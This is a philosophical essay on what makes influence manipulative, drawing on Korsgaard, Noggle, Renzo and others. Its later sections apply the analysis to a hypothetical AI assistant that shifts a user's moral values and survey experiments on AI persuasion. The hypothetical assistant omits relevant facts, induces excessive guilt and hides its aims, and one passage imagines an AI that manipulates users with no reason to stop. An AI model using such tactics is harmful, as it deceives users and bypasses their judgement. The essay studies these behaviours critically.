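The argument depends most on its third step. If Tonya ended a friendship, she would lose the reasons that came with it, but she would still need some identity, because without one she would have no reasons and could not act. Korsgaard traces this need to Tonya's nature as a reflective being. Whenever Tonya treats a role as a source of reasons, she relies on the importance of being a creature that needs such roles. Korsgaard later restated the idea in *Valuing Our Humanity*, writing that by taking what is good for us to be worth pursuing, "we express the value we necessarily place upon ourselves."

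In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard concludes that human beings are valuable and that "Enlightenment morality is true." To reach that conclusion, she also has to show that Tonya must value humanity in other people. Her quick argument is that every rational being has the same capacity, so it would be incoherent to value it only in oneself. Her longer argument borrows from Wittgenstein, who argued that there could not be a language that only one person could understand. Korsgaard claims that an egoist's reasons would be private in a similar way, and that reasons must be public to be reasons at all. If so, the colleague's wish for credit gives Egon a reason too.

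The suspicion that this argument relies on moral realism is related to Barry Stroud's objection to all arguments that start from something people undeniably do and work out what makes it possible. He thought they could show only what people must believe, not that the belief is true. Stern replies that Korsgaard claims no more than this. She agrees with Hume that nothing has value from the point of view of the universe, and she compares value to colour, which nobody would find by opening a person's skull. She concludes that anyone who acts must find humanity valuable, and she thinks it makes no sense to ask whether it is valuable from nobody's point of view. Her argument therefore assumes no independent moral facts. Stern thinks one version of it succeeds as far as Tonya's own humanity, if we grant Korsgaard's case against realism.

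The argument is weaker when extended to other people. John Skorupski objects that an egoist's reasons aren't private, because others can understand them and even accept that they are good reasons for him. Two chess players understand why the other wants to win, but neither has a reason to help. Egon could accept that his colleague must value her capacity for choice, just as he must value his own, and conclude only that they are rivals.

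### Ends that the target cannot share

If the extension works, Kant's principle is that people must never treat humanity, their own or anyone else's, merely as a means. The word "merely" matters because a passenger can acceptably use a bus driver as a means of getting to work. Kant's example of a violation is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he doesn't intend to. Kant says the lender cannot possibly agree to this treatment.

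In "The Right to Lie" (1986), Korsgaard takes "cannot" literally. The lender may be generous and might have given the money if asked. But the borrower's deception makes him think he is making a loan, so he has no opportunity to decide whether to make the gift the borrower really wants.

Onora O'Neill, another Kantian, drew a similar conclusion in "Between Consenting Adults" (1985) by comparing kinds of consent. Actual consent can be worth little, since people agree to things they don't understand or are afraid to refuse. Hypothetical consent, meaning what someone would agree to if fully rational, can be used to override what she actually wants. O'Neill thought it matters more that people have a genuine possibility of consenting or refusing. Deception removes that possibility by hiding what they would be agreeing to or refusing, and coercion by making the consequences of refusal too severe.

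Tonya's case shows how the Kantian approach differs from the target's-standpoint standard. She gave her savings to relieve famine without knowing that Irving would earn a commission on the donation. Even if he could prove that her deepest values supported the donation and that she wouldn't have minded the commission, he gave her no chance to decide whether to accept it.

### How Noggle and Renzo explain the wrong

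Manipulators don't always hide their aims, so deception alone is too narrow an explanation. Noggle also considered a contract-based explanation. Charles Fried had argued that anyone who asserts something implicitly promises that she believes it. Noggle doubted that people make a similar promise to everyone not to manipulate them, because outsiders can rarely tell when someone has broken it. He thought friends and partners implicitly agree not to manipulate one another, but he needed another explanation for strangers.

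Noggle found it in the goals people have simply as rational agents. They aim to believe what is true, to reason from what is relevant, and to act on the results of their reasoning. Someone who tries to give them false beliefs or unreasonable desires is trying to thwart those goals. He connected emotions with moral agency instead, since emotions attach people to what they care about. He thought manipulation is wrong because trying to thwart a person's rational or moral agency is treating her as less than a person.

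The part about belief and desire assumes no moral facts, because almost everyone has these goals and an observer can see when someone works against them. The part about emotion is harder to defend, because no one can say that Irving thwarted Tonya's goal of feeling what is fitting without knowing how much guilt was fitting. Noggle's explanation also doesn't fully match his definition. He says that leading people away from the ideals is wrong because the ideals really are ideal, but he defines manipulation by what the influencer considers ideal. When the racist principal deliberately encourages his student out of pity, he knowingly leads her away from his own ideal for her, but he doesn't thwart any goal that she has as a rational agent.

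Massimo Renzo's explanation depends less on ideals. In work from 2025 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he argues that a manipulator relies on the target's ability to respond to reasons rather than switching it off. Iago needed Othello to notice the handkerchief, draw a conclusion and act on it. If he had drugged Othello and moved his hand, he would have used only Othello's body. Renzo describes the victim's agency as "coopted by the manipulator and turned against itself". Since Kant identified humanity with rational agency, manipulating someone is an especially direct way of using their humanity as a means.

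Manipulation for the target's own good poses an obvious difficulty. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving plays on her fears to keep her away. He seems to be serving her ends, not his own. Renzo answers that Irving has made her happiness his end but has not treated her as someone "free to choose whether to pursue" her ends and how to pursue them. The end he imposes on her is that she achieve her goal.

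This seems right if Tonya never asked for such help. People can reconsider their goals, and it is up to them whether they do. That answer is less convincing if Tonya had told Irving beforehand to use any trick he liked if she weakened. He would then be carrying out her decision, and she would have had the chance to refuse that O'Neill considers essential. Renzo's answer doesn't imply that Irving should have done nothing. Noggle, who saw all manipulation as degrading, thought this always counts against it but may not be decisive.

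### Three questions about the means

These explanations suggest a standard by which influence is wrongfully manipulative if it uses or thwarts the target's capacity to act on reasons instead of respecting it. An observer can apply this standard by asking three questions about the influencer's method.

1. Could the target know what the influencer is doing, and why, without the influence losing its hold on her?
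2. Could she assess it? She needs relevant information, enough time and a clear enough head to decide whether he has given her a good reason.
3. Could she refuse, without the influencer making her pay for refusing?

If the answer to any of these is no, the influencer is getting a result through her agency without leaving the decision to her. Plain coercion fails the last question too, so this standard must also be combined with an account of trickery or pressure.

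Iago's plan would fail if Othello knew about it, and so would the bank swindler's if his target knew. The job applicant loses little if the interviewer realises that he dressed up, since interviewers expect it. Irving passes the test in the year when he argued openly with Tonya. He fails it in the year when he wore her down, because she was too tired to assess what he said and lost his warmth when she disagreed. Neither verdict on Irving requires deciding whether her guilt should have been at 2 or 7.

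On this standard, an influencer can be sincere and still manipulate someone. The principal may honestly believe that unthinking fear is ideal for his student, but he uses a tone of voice meant to stop her assessing what he tells her. Egon wrongs his colleague when he lies about the meeting, but not when his resolve weakens and he tells her the truth, which reverses the awkward results of Noggle's definition. The coherence of the target's values doesn't matter either. Irving passes when he openly describes the victims' pain to Caligula, and so does a courtier who openly reminds Caligula how much he used to enjoy torture. These results are uncomfortable together, but we can condemn the courtier for encouraging cruelty without calling him a manipulator.

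Influence can also fail this test when all the arguments are good. Breakey (2023) describes Anna, who tries to persuade Bob of something she believes is true and deliberately leaves out facts that she expects would mislead him. Every reason she gives is accurate and relevant, and Bob has agreed to the discussion, but Breakey still thinks she manipulates him. The three questions help to explain why. Bob thinks he is weighing the relevant considerations, but Anna has already weighed some of them for him, and he would probably trust her conclusion less if he knew. A pupil whose teacher leaves out complications is in a different position if he knows that the introductory lesson is simplified.

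Defenders of nudges sometimes point out that a surgeon has to describe the odds in one way or another, so she can't avoid influencing the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the case of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a crowded subway car. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. The surgeon can also give both the survival and death rates and explain that people react differently to them, so that the patient can take his own reaction into account.

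Refusal is the hardest of the three to judge. Hansel's sulk hides nothing from Gretel, who knows what he wants and can think about it clearly. The objection is that he will spoil her evening if she chooses the restaurant. But refusing often has unpleasant consequences, and it isn't manipulative to mention them. A friend who says she will be hurt if you miss her wedding may only be telling the truth. We can ask whether the influencer creates or worsens the consequences in order to change the decision. The friend would be hurt anyway, whereas Hansel would cheer up as soon as Gretel gave in. This test is better than asking whether the consequences are fair, which would depend on what each person is entitled to and so bring back the kind of moral question the standard was meant to avoid. It doesn't settle every case, because people don't always know why they are sulking.

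### Whether agency can support a moral requirement

We can use the questions whether or not we accept Korsgaard's argument, but their authority over people like Egon depends on it. Street denies that the argument can work. She holds that no "substantive moral conclusions" follow from the standpoint of normative judgement as such (quoted in Walden 2018, *Practical Reason Not as Such*).

Critics can challenge Korsgaard's step from valuing things to valuing the person who values them. Skorupski asks why there couldn't be worthwhile things to do even if humanity were worthless. Stern suggests Korsgaard would find it just as mysterious for things to be valuable in themselves. That is a fair reply to a realist, but not to Street, who agrees that value comes from valuing. She can say that people can give things value without needing to have value themselves, much as an unmarried registrar can marry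 a couple.

Korsgaard needs to show more than that immoral people have unattractive identities. Her example is a Mafioso, who she thinks fails as a rational agent because no universal principle could coherently justify his conduct. A Humean will ask exactly where the incoherence lies. If it is only that the Mafioso values his own agency and not his victims', Korsgaard is assuming what she is trying to prove.

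*How We Can Be Free* (2025) offers Kantians some help by arguing that the requirement to take the means to one's ends and the categorical imperative both arise from the nature of action, so that conforming to both is part of acting. If that is right, Street cannot easily treat the categorical imperative as optional while keeping the requirement about means, which her own theory relies on. But Korsgaard concedes that a rational egoist can satisfy the categorical imperative as she understands it, so Kantians would still need to show how the argument leads to respect for other people.

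David Enoch, a moral realist, raised a different objection in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). Even if nobody counts as an agent unless she values humanity, Enoch imagines someone replying that she doesn't care whether she is an agent. She is content to be a "shmagent", who does much the same things as an agent but lacks whatever aims and commitments agency requires. Criticising her for being a bad agent would be like criticising someone's chess when she is only moving the pieces about for fun. Enoch therefore asks what reason she has to be an agent.

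The usual answer is that she cannot opt out of agency. People can stop playing chess, but anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already acting as one. Enoch replies that being unable to leave a game does not give anyone a reason to play it well. A prisoner whose guards force him to play chess every day may see no point in winning. The reply has some force, but the comparison is imperfect. The prisoner has other standards by which to judge the game, and it isn't clear what standards anyone would have outside agency.

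If Street or Enoch is right, Egon may treat his colleague as a tool without any failure of reasoning. But he still lied to her, and she could not have agreed to what he was doing. The objections therefore weaken the claim that everyone has a reason to respect agency much more than they weaken the standard's ability to identify influence that doesn't respect it. People who already care about making their own decisions can adopt the three questions on Humean or expressivist grounds. They may also care about the consequences. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, combines the Kantian objection that manipulation insults people's dignity with the welfarist objection that it displaces the choices of those whose lives are at stake.

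Walden suggests that Korsgaard and Street have overlooked some possible sources of reasons, "further factors" that lie between agency as such and a person's particular values and shape what she does. One is the norms she has internalised. When Walden's character Igor joins the queue at a museum, he sees a row of people as something to wait in, and pushing past them hardly occurs to him. Walden compares such norms to the grammar of a language. People could have spoken differently, but a speaker doesn't choose her grammar as she chooses what to say, and she can't change it at will. Another factor is the body. Igor uses his arm to reach for a cup of tea because he can't move the cup by thought alone.

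Walden writes about constructivism, not manipulation, but his proposal could give the three questions a basis wider than one person's tastes and more modest than Korsgaard's. People learn norms about honest dealing and fair pressure much as they learn to queue, and a manipulator often depends on his target following them. But Igor may also belong to an honour culture that has taught him to answer an insult with a duel, and some cultures teach students to defer to men like the principal. Such norms would support the principal's methods. Facts about bodies vary less. Everyone thinks badly without sleep and has limited attention, so people in any culture have some reason to object when someone exploits these limits to change their minds.

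### Emotional appeals and courtship

Thomas Hill attributes to Kant the idea that people should "reason with others rather than to manipulate them by nonrational techniques". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this standard could make cold, intellectual argument the only acceptable way to influence anyone. Graphic warnings about smoking and asking a bully to imagine how his victim feels would both be suspect under it.

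The three questions do not have this result, because a person can know about an emotional appeal, assess it and refuse it. Tonya can see that Irving is trying to move her. Her distress may even help her to assess the famine, if she had never pictured what the numbers meant. Noggle's view supports this, since he thought that emotions draw attention to what matters and that people would be mere calculators without them. Strong feeling can also prevent someone from thinking, but an observer can often tell whether it is helping or preventing thought by what the influencer does next. If Irving is willing to let Tonya decide tomorrow, he leaves her able to assess the appeal, but if he insists that she sign tonight, he is relying on her being too upset to assess it.

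On the "indifference view" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, as on Klenk's account of negligence, whether influence is manipulative depends instead on whether the influencer chose the method in order to reveal reasons. A charity might choose a photograph because it shows what a typical family is going through, or because it brought in the most money in a trial. The same photograph could do both, and donors would then have the same chance to assess it whichever reason the charity had. The charity's reason still matters, because it predicts what the charity will do when the photograph that raises the most money is misleading.

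Avoiding manipulation also doesn't require leaving people alone. Galley's dissertation *The Ethics of Persuasion* argues that it is presumptively wrong to give up on persuading someone because you distrust her ability to engage with moral reasons, since doing so is paternalistic. If Irving said nothing because he had decided that Tonya was too selfish to understand an argument about famine, he would not manipulate her, but he would show little respect for her agency.

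In a 2005 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, Sarah Buss questions whether manipulation has much to do with autonomy. She argues that manipulators usually leave their targets able to choose, and count on them to do so. She adds that an autonomous person would have no good reason to reject all manipulation and deception, because they are "often quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate through behaviour that could fairly be called manipulative.

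One reply is that false beliefs and pressure do reduce autonomy, because they make it harder for people to achieve their chosen ends. Renzo's account offers a better reply because it accepts Buss's first point. On his view, the target keeps her ability to choose, and the manipulator wrongs her by using it. A teacher who tricks a student into taking a course may leave her more autonomous in the long run and still have used her judgement to get a decision she had no real chance to make.

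Buss's point about love needs a different reply. Someone who waits a day before answering a message, so as not to seem too eager, is playing a game that the other person probably knows and may be playing too. Theatregoers likewise expect the actors to work on their feelings. In both cases, the influence could still work if people knew what was going on, and they can leave. But when a man pretends to want children because he knows his girlfriend would otherwise end the relationship, she hasn't joined a game. He is preventing her from taking into account the fact that matters most to her in one of the most important decisions of her life.

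Cohen counts some harmless influence as manipulation, such as when someone uses non-rational means to calm another person's insecurities so that they can get on. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, he argues that no wrong-making feature, including disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case, so manipulation as such is not even *pro tanto* wrong. A defender of the rational-agency standard can accept this, because the standard picks out only wrongful manipulation. If a host seats a nervous guest beside the kindest person in the room and doesn't mention why, the guest could probably find out without feeling any less at ease. But if the host falsely tells her that everyone has been longing to meet her, her confidence depends on her not finding out. The standard counts this lie as a very small wrong.

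## Judging an AI that sincerely promotes its own values

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to plan her meals for a month. The assistant believes animal suffering deserves a weight of 8 out of 10 in choices about food, where 0 means it doesn't count and 10 means it outweighs everything else. The user gives it a 2, so she avoids veal but otherwise eats what she likes. If she knew the facts and thought her values through, she would give it a 4 and eat meat about once a week. By the end of the month the assistant has brought her to 8, and she has given up animal products.

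The numbers are invented, and the case assumes that the assistant has intentions and ideals for its users, which existing systems may not have. This assumption lets us ask how much the assistant's sincerity excuses.

### The same change under four standards

On Noggle's standard, the assistant does not manipulate the user, because the gap measured by the assistant's ideals falls from 6 to 0. It does manipulate her if the gap is measured by her own reflective standpoint, since that gap grows from 2 to 4.

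The improved-sensibility standard depends on what weight the person judging thinks a better sensibility would support. If that weight is 7, the assistant has brought the user closer to what is fitting by moving her from 2 to 8, because the gap falls from 5 to 1. If it is 5, the gap stays at 3, but she now cares too much instead of too little. These faults are equal if only the size of the gap counts, though a thoughtful person might not see them as equal. Since 5 is halfway between 2 and 8, two observers who disagree about whether the assistant led her astray are disagreeing about whether the right weight is above or below 5.

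The rational-agency standard gives no verdict yet, because it concerns how the assistant changed her mind and the numbers show only the result.

The verdict from the user's standpoint also depends on where the assistant stops. If it had stopped at 4, it would have brought her exactly to what her values support, and if it had stopped at 6, it would have left her no further away than she began. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes a similar standard for AI. On his account, an AI system's statement is misleading if it tends to move people further from the beliefs or choices they would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions, where they have seen all the relevant information available to humanity and have had enough time to think. Tarsney does not assume that people in these conditions reason well, because he wants researchers to be able to put real people in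 roughly these conditions and see what they conclude. The standard does not depend on the AI's mental states, so it would still apply if the assistant had no ideals.

For beliefs, Tarsney counts overshooting as misleading. If someone would be 40% sure of a claim after reflection, a statement that takes her from 20% to 80% misleads her. For choices, he compares only the option she takes with the one she would otherwise have taken, so the verdict on the assistant could depend on how the user would rank the two diets with a weight of 4. She might regard giving up animal products as worse than her old diet because she would miss eating with her family, or as better because her old diet neglected something she cares about. If she would regard it as better, the assistant has not manipulated her choice, even though it overshot the weight.

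Tarsney prefers this standard to an objective one partly to rule out AI paternalism. An assistant that aimed at the objective good might try to offset people's selfishness by exaggerating the psychological benefits of giving to charity. He argues that allowing this would in effect mean optimising AI systems to promote the values of their developers or regulators.

A similar worry applies to Noggle's standard. Suppose a company selling plant-based meat trains an assistant to sincerely hold that animal suffering deserves an 8, while its managers think a 2 is reasonable. By that standard, the assistant is not manipulative, though the managers may be. Irving needed a year of commissions to talk himself into sincerity, but a developer may be able to train an AI to be sincere before anyone uses it. Sincerity is therefore weaker evidence of innocence in an AI than in a person.

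Judging the company instead of the AI does not resolve the question. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, assumes that AI systems have no intentions and evaluates the people who deploy them. McKenna adapts a definition from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, on which these people rationally persuade a user if they use the technology to change her attitude only by giving her reasons, she changes it because she recognises some of those reasons, and they intend all of this. The definition does not require them to believe the conclusion, so the cynical company could satisfy it.

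### Changing the means

Suppose the assistant argues honestly. It tells the user that it gives animal suffering an 8, sets out its reasons and the best objections to them, and plans whatever meals she wants in the meantime. *Crocodile Tears*, from Harvard's Ash Center, similarly recommends that AI models answering moral questions state how much weight they give different values. The user can know what the assistant is doing, assess it and refuse, so the assistant passes the rational-agency standard. Someone with an improved sensibility would probably approve of the method too, whatever she thought of the result.

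The assistant still led the user astray by her own standards, because 8 is further from 4 than 2 is. But the estimate of 4 may have been wrong. Honest argument with full information and plenty of time is close to Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions, so if she settles on 8 after it, 8 may be what she endorses on reflection. Alternatively, the arguments may have changed her deeper values, as Alex's friend changed his. In that case the assistant led her astray only by the standards of values she has since given up, and she might have approved of its method even when she held them.

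Honesty also affects how the assistant words its conclusion. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, holds that a moral demand applies to a person only if she accepts it, or fails to accept it because of ignorance, poor reasoning or some mental defect such as confusion. He thinks a demand not to make animals suffer needlessly, for example, applies to some people and not to others. If the user's values support only a 4, on his view no demand to give animal suffering an 8 applies to her. Harman adds that a relativist who simply calls an act wrong presupposes that her listener shares the relevant morality. By that usage, an assistant that told the user she ought to give animal suffering an 8 would imply that her own values commit her to it. The assistant could accurately say that it gives animal suffering an 8 itself. An expressivist could use "ought" without implying anything about the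 user's values, but the user might not notice the difference.

The conversation may also be less mutual than it looks. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) draws on Jürgen Habermas, who based ethics on the conditions of open discussion. It argues that chatbots are not proper communicative agents, because they adapt to what users write without reflecting on their own norms and revising them. If this is true of the assistant, it can change her mind through argument but can't revise its own values in response to what she says. That alone doesn't make it manipulative, since a book can also persuade a reader without being able to respond to objections. But the assistant would mislead her if it pretended to be open to persuasion.

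Even when the assistant's arguments are good, they may not be what persuades the user. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that a language model's moral advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. If the user moves to 8 only because the assistant recommends it, she has not used her chance to assess the assistant's reasons.

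An assistant could also hide what it is doing. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers instructed a chatbot to act as an ethics coach with a "neutral position" while subtly changing users' ratings of how immoral an event was. It was told to raise ratings below 5 and lower ratings above 5, on a scale from 1 to 9, without stating the direction. Because the chatbot pushed people in opposite directions depending on where they started, it was not promoting a value of its own, and Noggle's standard has trouble condemning it. The rational-agency standard can condemn it, because users would probably have trusted the coach less if they had known its instructions.

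Sincerity can even make concealment more tempting. McKenna notes that a chatbot will argue on request that eating meat is wrong, unproblematic or morally right, and compares such systems to the Sophists, who taught people to argue for any conclusion. But McKenna adds that people with a stake in what others believe sometimes lie to persuade them. Unlike a chatbot with no commitments, an assistant committed to 8 could have a motive to slant the evidence.

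Suppose the assistant describes the conditions in chicken sheds accurately but leaves out scientists' doubts about whether mussels feel anything. By Noggle's standard, it manipulates the user if it thinks the doubts are relevant and omits them because they would weaken its case, even though she ends up giving the issue exactly the weight it thinks she should. It doesn't manipulate her if it sincerely thinks the doubts are irrelevant. The rational-agency standard depends more on whether she would have wanted to know about the doubts, since she can't properly assess whether to give up mussels without knowing about them.

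The assistant could also use guilt. Suppose it thinks a guilt level of 3 is fitting for someone who has always eaten meat, and the user's level is 1. It raises her guilt to 9 because only this will bring her to a weight of 8. Raising her guilt closes the gap for her weight but widens the gap for her guilt from 2 to 6, so it is manipulation by Noggle's standard, even though the assistant sincerely holds the value it promotes. The tactic probably fails the rational-agency standard too, because the guilt would influence her much less if she learned that the assistant itself considered it excessive. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) notes more generally that persuasion toward good ends may still use manipulative means.

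### What the assistant knows about the user

Noggle's standard depends on what the assistant considers ideal for this particular user. Suppose she is recovering from an eating disorder, and the assistant thinks that people in her position should give animal suffering only a 3 until they are well. If it doesn't know about her illness, it brings her to 8 in good faith. If it knows and still brings her to 8 for the animals' sake, the gap between her rating and the one it considers ideal for her grows from 1 to 5, so it manipulates her by Noggle's standard.

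From the user's standpoint, whether the assistant is manipulative depends on what it believes about her values. If it wrongly believes that they support 8, perhaps because she once mentioned that she loves animals, it misleads her without being manipulative. If it knows that they support 4, even openly arguing for 8 counts as manipulative, which few people would accept. If it never considers what she values, it is reckless, because it could have asked.

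Asking her may not reveal what she would think on reflection, which is hard to measure. Tarsney suggests comparing people's views before they use a system, after they use it, and in semi-ideal conditions, but estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* proposes a more practical benchmark, that an AI should influence people much as deliberative polling does. In deliberative polling, a sample of the public discusses an issue after receiving balanced information. Comparing an assistant's influence with the poll's could show that the assistant moves people much further than discussion does, but not that this user's own values support 4, since she may be unlike the people in the sample.

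Under the rational-agency standard, the assistant's knowledge of the user matters differently. If the assistant knows that she feels guilty very easily, it can foresee that a description other people would weigh calmly may leave her unable to think. If it couldn't have known this, she may still have been unable to assess what it told her, but the assistant is less to blame.

The table shows the verdicts. The method of influence does not affect how far 8 is from 5 or 7, so in every row after the first, the improved-sensibility column shows the verdict on the method.

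| What the assistant does | Assistant's ideals | User's standpoint | Improved sensibility | Rational agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves her from 2 to 8 by unknown means | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Gap shrinks if 7 is fitting, stays the same if 5 is | No verdict |
| Argues honestly, knowing that her values support 4 | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Acceptable method | Not manipulative |
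| Argues honestly, wrongly believing that her values support 8 | Not manipulative | Leads her astray without acting manipulatively | Acceptable method | Not manipulative |
| Omits facts that it thinks relevant | Manipulative | Manipulative | Objectionable method | Manipulative |
| Omits facts that it thinks irrelevant, knowing that her values support 4 | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Objectionable if she would have wanted to know them | Manipulative if she would have wanted to know them |
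| Produces guilt that it thinks excessive | Manipulative | Manipulative | Objectionable method | Manipulative |
| Argues for 8 while hiding its view that 3 is right for her | Manipulative | Manipulative | Objectionable method | Manipulative |

The standards differ most on honest argument and least on methods that the assistant has to hide. McKenna predicts that even if people agreed on conditions for acceptable AI persuasion, their disagreements over whether a given system met them would become a new subject of political conflict. This is a serious problem for a condition such as promoting only true conclusions, since people who think eating meat is harmless will deny that an assistant arguing against it meets the condition. It is a smaller problem for a requirement that the assistant disclose its aim, because people can often check a record of the conversation.

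### Three ways to condemn the assistant

Someone who condemns the assistant may mean that its act is manipulation, that people have reasons to oppose it, or that the assistant itself has a reason to stop. These claims usually go together when people condemn one another, because most manipulators care at least a little about honesty or about the person they manipulate. But an act can be manipulation without people having reason to oppose it. For example, an interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing a bomb manipulates him, but most people would not try to stop her.

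On Noggle's standard, an assistant that manipulates someone usually has some reason to stop. When it makes the user feel guilt that it considers excessive, it acts against its own view of what is good for her, even if it thinks the animals matter more. On the other standards, it may have no such reason, because it can disregard the user's values or bypass her judgement without acting against anything it cares about.

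An AI could have consistent but alien values. Suppose it values only the reduction of animal suffering, makes no factual mistakes, and treats users' judgement as one more thing that affects how many animals suffer. It omits facts and makes users feel guilty whenever this serves its goal. This is manipulation by the rational-agency standard, but it might not be by Noggle's, because the AI may have no view about how guilty anyone ought to feel.

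People who want to make up their own minds have reasons to oppose this AI, even if they already give animal suffering an 8. Those reasons come from their own values, so they don't depend on whether the AI shares those values.

It is harder to say whether the AI has a reason to stop. In *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame*, Bernard Williams (1989) holds that all reasons for action are internal, meaning roughly that a person could reach them by deliberating from motives she already has. On this view, the AI might have a practical reason to stop, for instance if users would find out and go back to eating meat. But it would lose that reason if nobody was likely to find out.

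In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman describes putting a similar case to his students. Invulnerable Martians land on Earth, care nothing for human beings and have no reason at all to spare them. Harman asks whether it would be wrong of the Martians to harm people. Some students say no. Others say yes but retract their answer when Harman reminds them that the Martians have no reason to refrain. Still others insist that the Martians must have a moral reason, and Harman takes this as strong evidence that these students are not relativists.

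The student who gives way assumes, as Harman does, that an act can't be wrong for someone who has no reason to avoid it. She could have rejected that assumption. Harman acknowledges that emotivists can apply their own moral principles to everyone. They can sincerely call the Martians' behaviour wrong without claiming that the Martians have any reason to stop. Students who give up the word "wrong" still have good reason to hide from the Martians. Likewise, people can oppose the AI whether or not they think its behaviour is wrong in Harman's sense.

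If one kind of blame implies that an agent had a reason to act differently, then blaming this AI in that way is a mistake. Users can still warn one another about it, and its developers can still retrain it or switch it off.

Kantians would say that the AI must have a reason to stop if it is a rational agent. If it can ask whether its aim gives it a reason to act, Korsgaard's argument implies that it must value its own capacity for rational choice, and therefore the user's. The step from its own capacity to the user's is the weakest part of that argument. The argument also applies only to systems that can reflect in this way, and an AI that cannot question its aim might still be very persuasive.

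Humeans can reply that such an AI, like a perfectly coherent Caligula, is unlikely to exist. The reply is weaker for an AI because it relies on a shared human nature that an AI doesn't have. But an assistant trained on human writing may well acquire some respect for honesty or for people's right to decide for themselves. If the meal-planning assistant has such values, a critic can show it that hiding facts from the user conflicts with them. Whether it has these values depends on how its training turned out. Unless the Kantian argument succeeds, coherence doesn't guarantee them, so an AI could manipulate people, and give them good reason to oppose it, without having any reason of its own to stop.

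## What experiments can show about AI influence on values

Suppose researchers gave the meal-planning assistant to a thousand people and found that, on average, they then gave animal suffering two more points out of ten. Most experiments on AI persuasion produce this kind of result. Researchers ask people's opinions, let them talk to a chatbot, ask again, and compare the change with that in a control group. Such a result would show that the assistant influences people, but not that it manipulates them, because some people may have moved closer to what their own values support and others further away.

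Each of the four standards requires a different measurement. To apply Noggle's, researchers must find out what weight the assistant thinks is right for each user, which experiments on AI systems' own preferences have not yet done. A standard based on the target's standpoint requires a record of her values before the influence began. Researchers would also benefit from knowing whether she still accepts her new opinion weeks later, after learning how she formed it, although a thorough manipulator can produce that acceptance too. The improved-sensibility standard needs judges to decide what weight would be fitting and whether the method was acceptable. For the rational-agency standard, researchers must examine the assistant's methods: what it hid, whether the user could assess what it told her, and how hard it was for her to disagree.

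### Persuasion about politics

Some of the largest experiments concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. They told the models to persuade each person of a position on one of 707 issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. When they told a model to rely on facts and evidence, people's agreement rose by 10.6 points out of 100 compared with a control group. When they told it only to be as persuasive as it could, agreement rose by 8.3 points. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people kept 36% to 42% of the original change.

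Facts worked better than storytelling or appeals to people's moral outlook, which is encouraging for the rational-agency standard. However, the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, far more than most people could check while talking. The average effect also doesn't distinguish people who changed their minds because of true claims from those persuaded by false ones. And because the researchers chose each position, the experiments don't show whether the models were leading people away from what the models themselves treated as right.

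The amount of information also seems to explain why AI now persuades people better than experts do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. More information can help people decide, but it can also overwhelm them. To tell which happened, researchers would have to test what participants had understood and give some of them a day to think it over.

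In another experiment by the same team, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. This is Irving's job, and as with Tonya's donation, we can't tell from the amount raised whether the donors had anything to complain about.

Researchers also can't infer what people will do from how their opinions change. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people in which AI increased the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. The experiments found no evidence that the AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. Janice's cancelled trip showed that influence can bring someone's action closer to her own values while moving her feelings further from them, so a study of manipulation has to measure both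 actions and feelings.

### Whether people notice, and whether noticing matters

The people in those experiments had agreed to discuss a set topic. Hidden influence in everyday use may work differently. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their earlier opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

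The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on the policy, these would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

People in the hidden group rated the chatbot about an eighth of a point higher, on a five-point scale, for seeming biased and for trying to persuade them, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. People who had the open conversation recognised much more clearly that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it still shifted their views. Concealment was therefore not what made the chatbot persuasive. But the experiment doesn't show that openness makes a chatbot more persuasive, because the open conversation also said much more about the policy, and 40% of the hidden group never encountered the argument.

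Research on writing assistants is less reassuring. In an early experiment, described in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that favoured one side changed both what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others have since tested whether people notice this influence and whether a warning protects them. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports two experiments.

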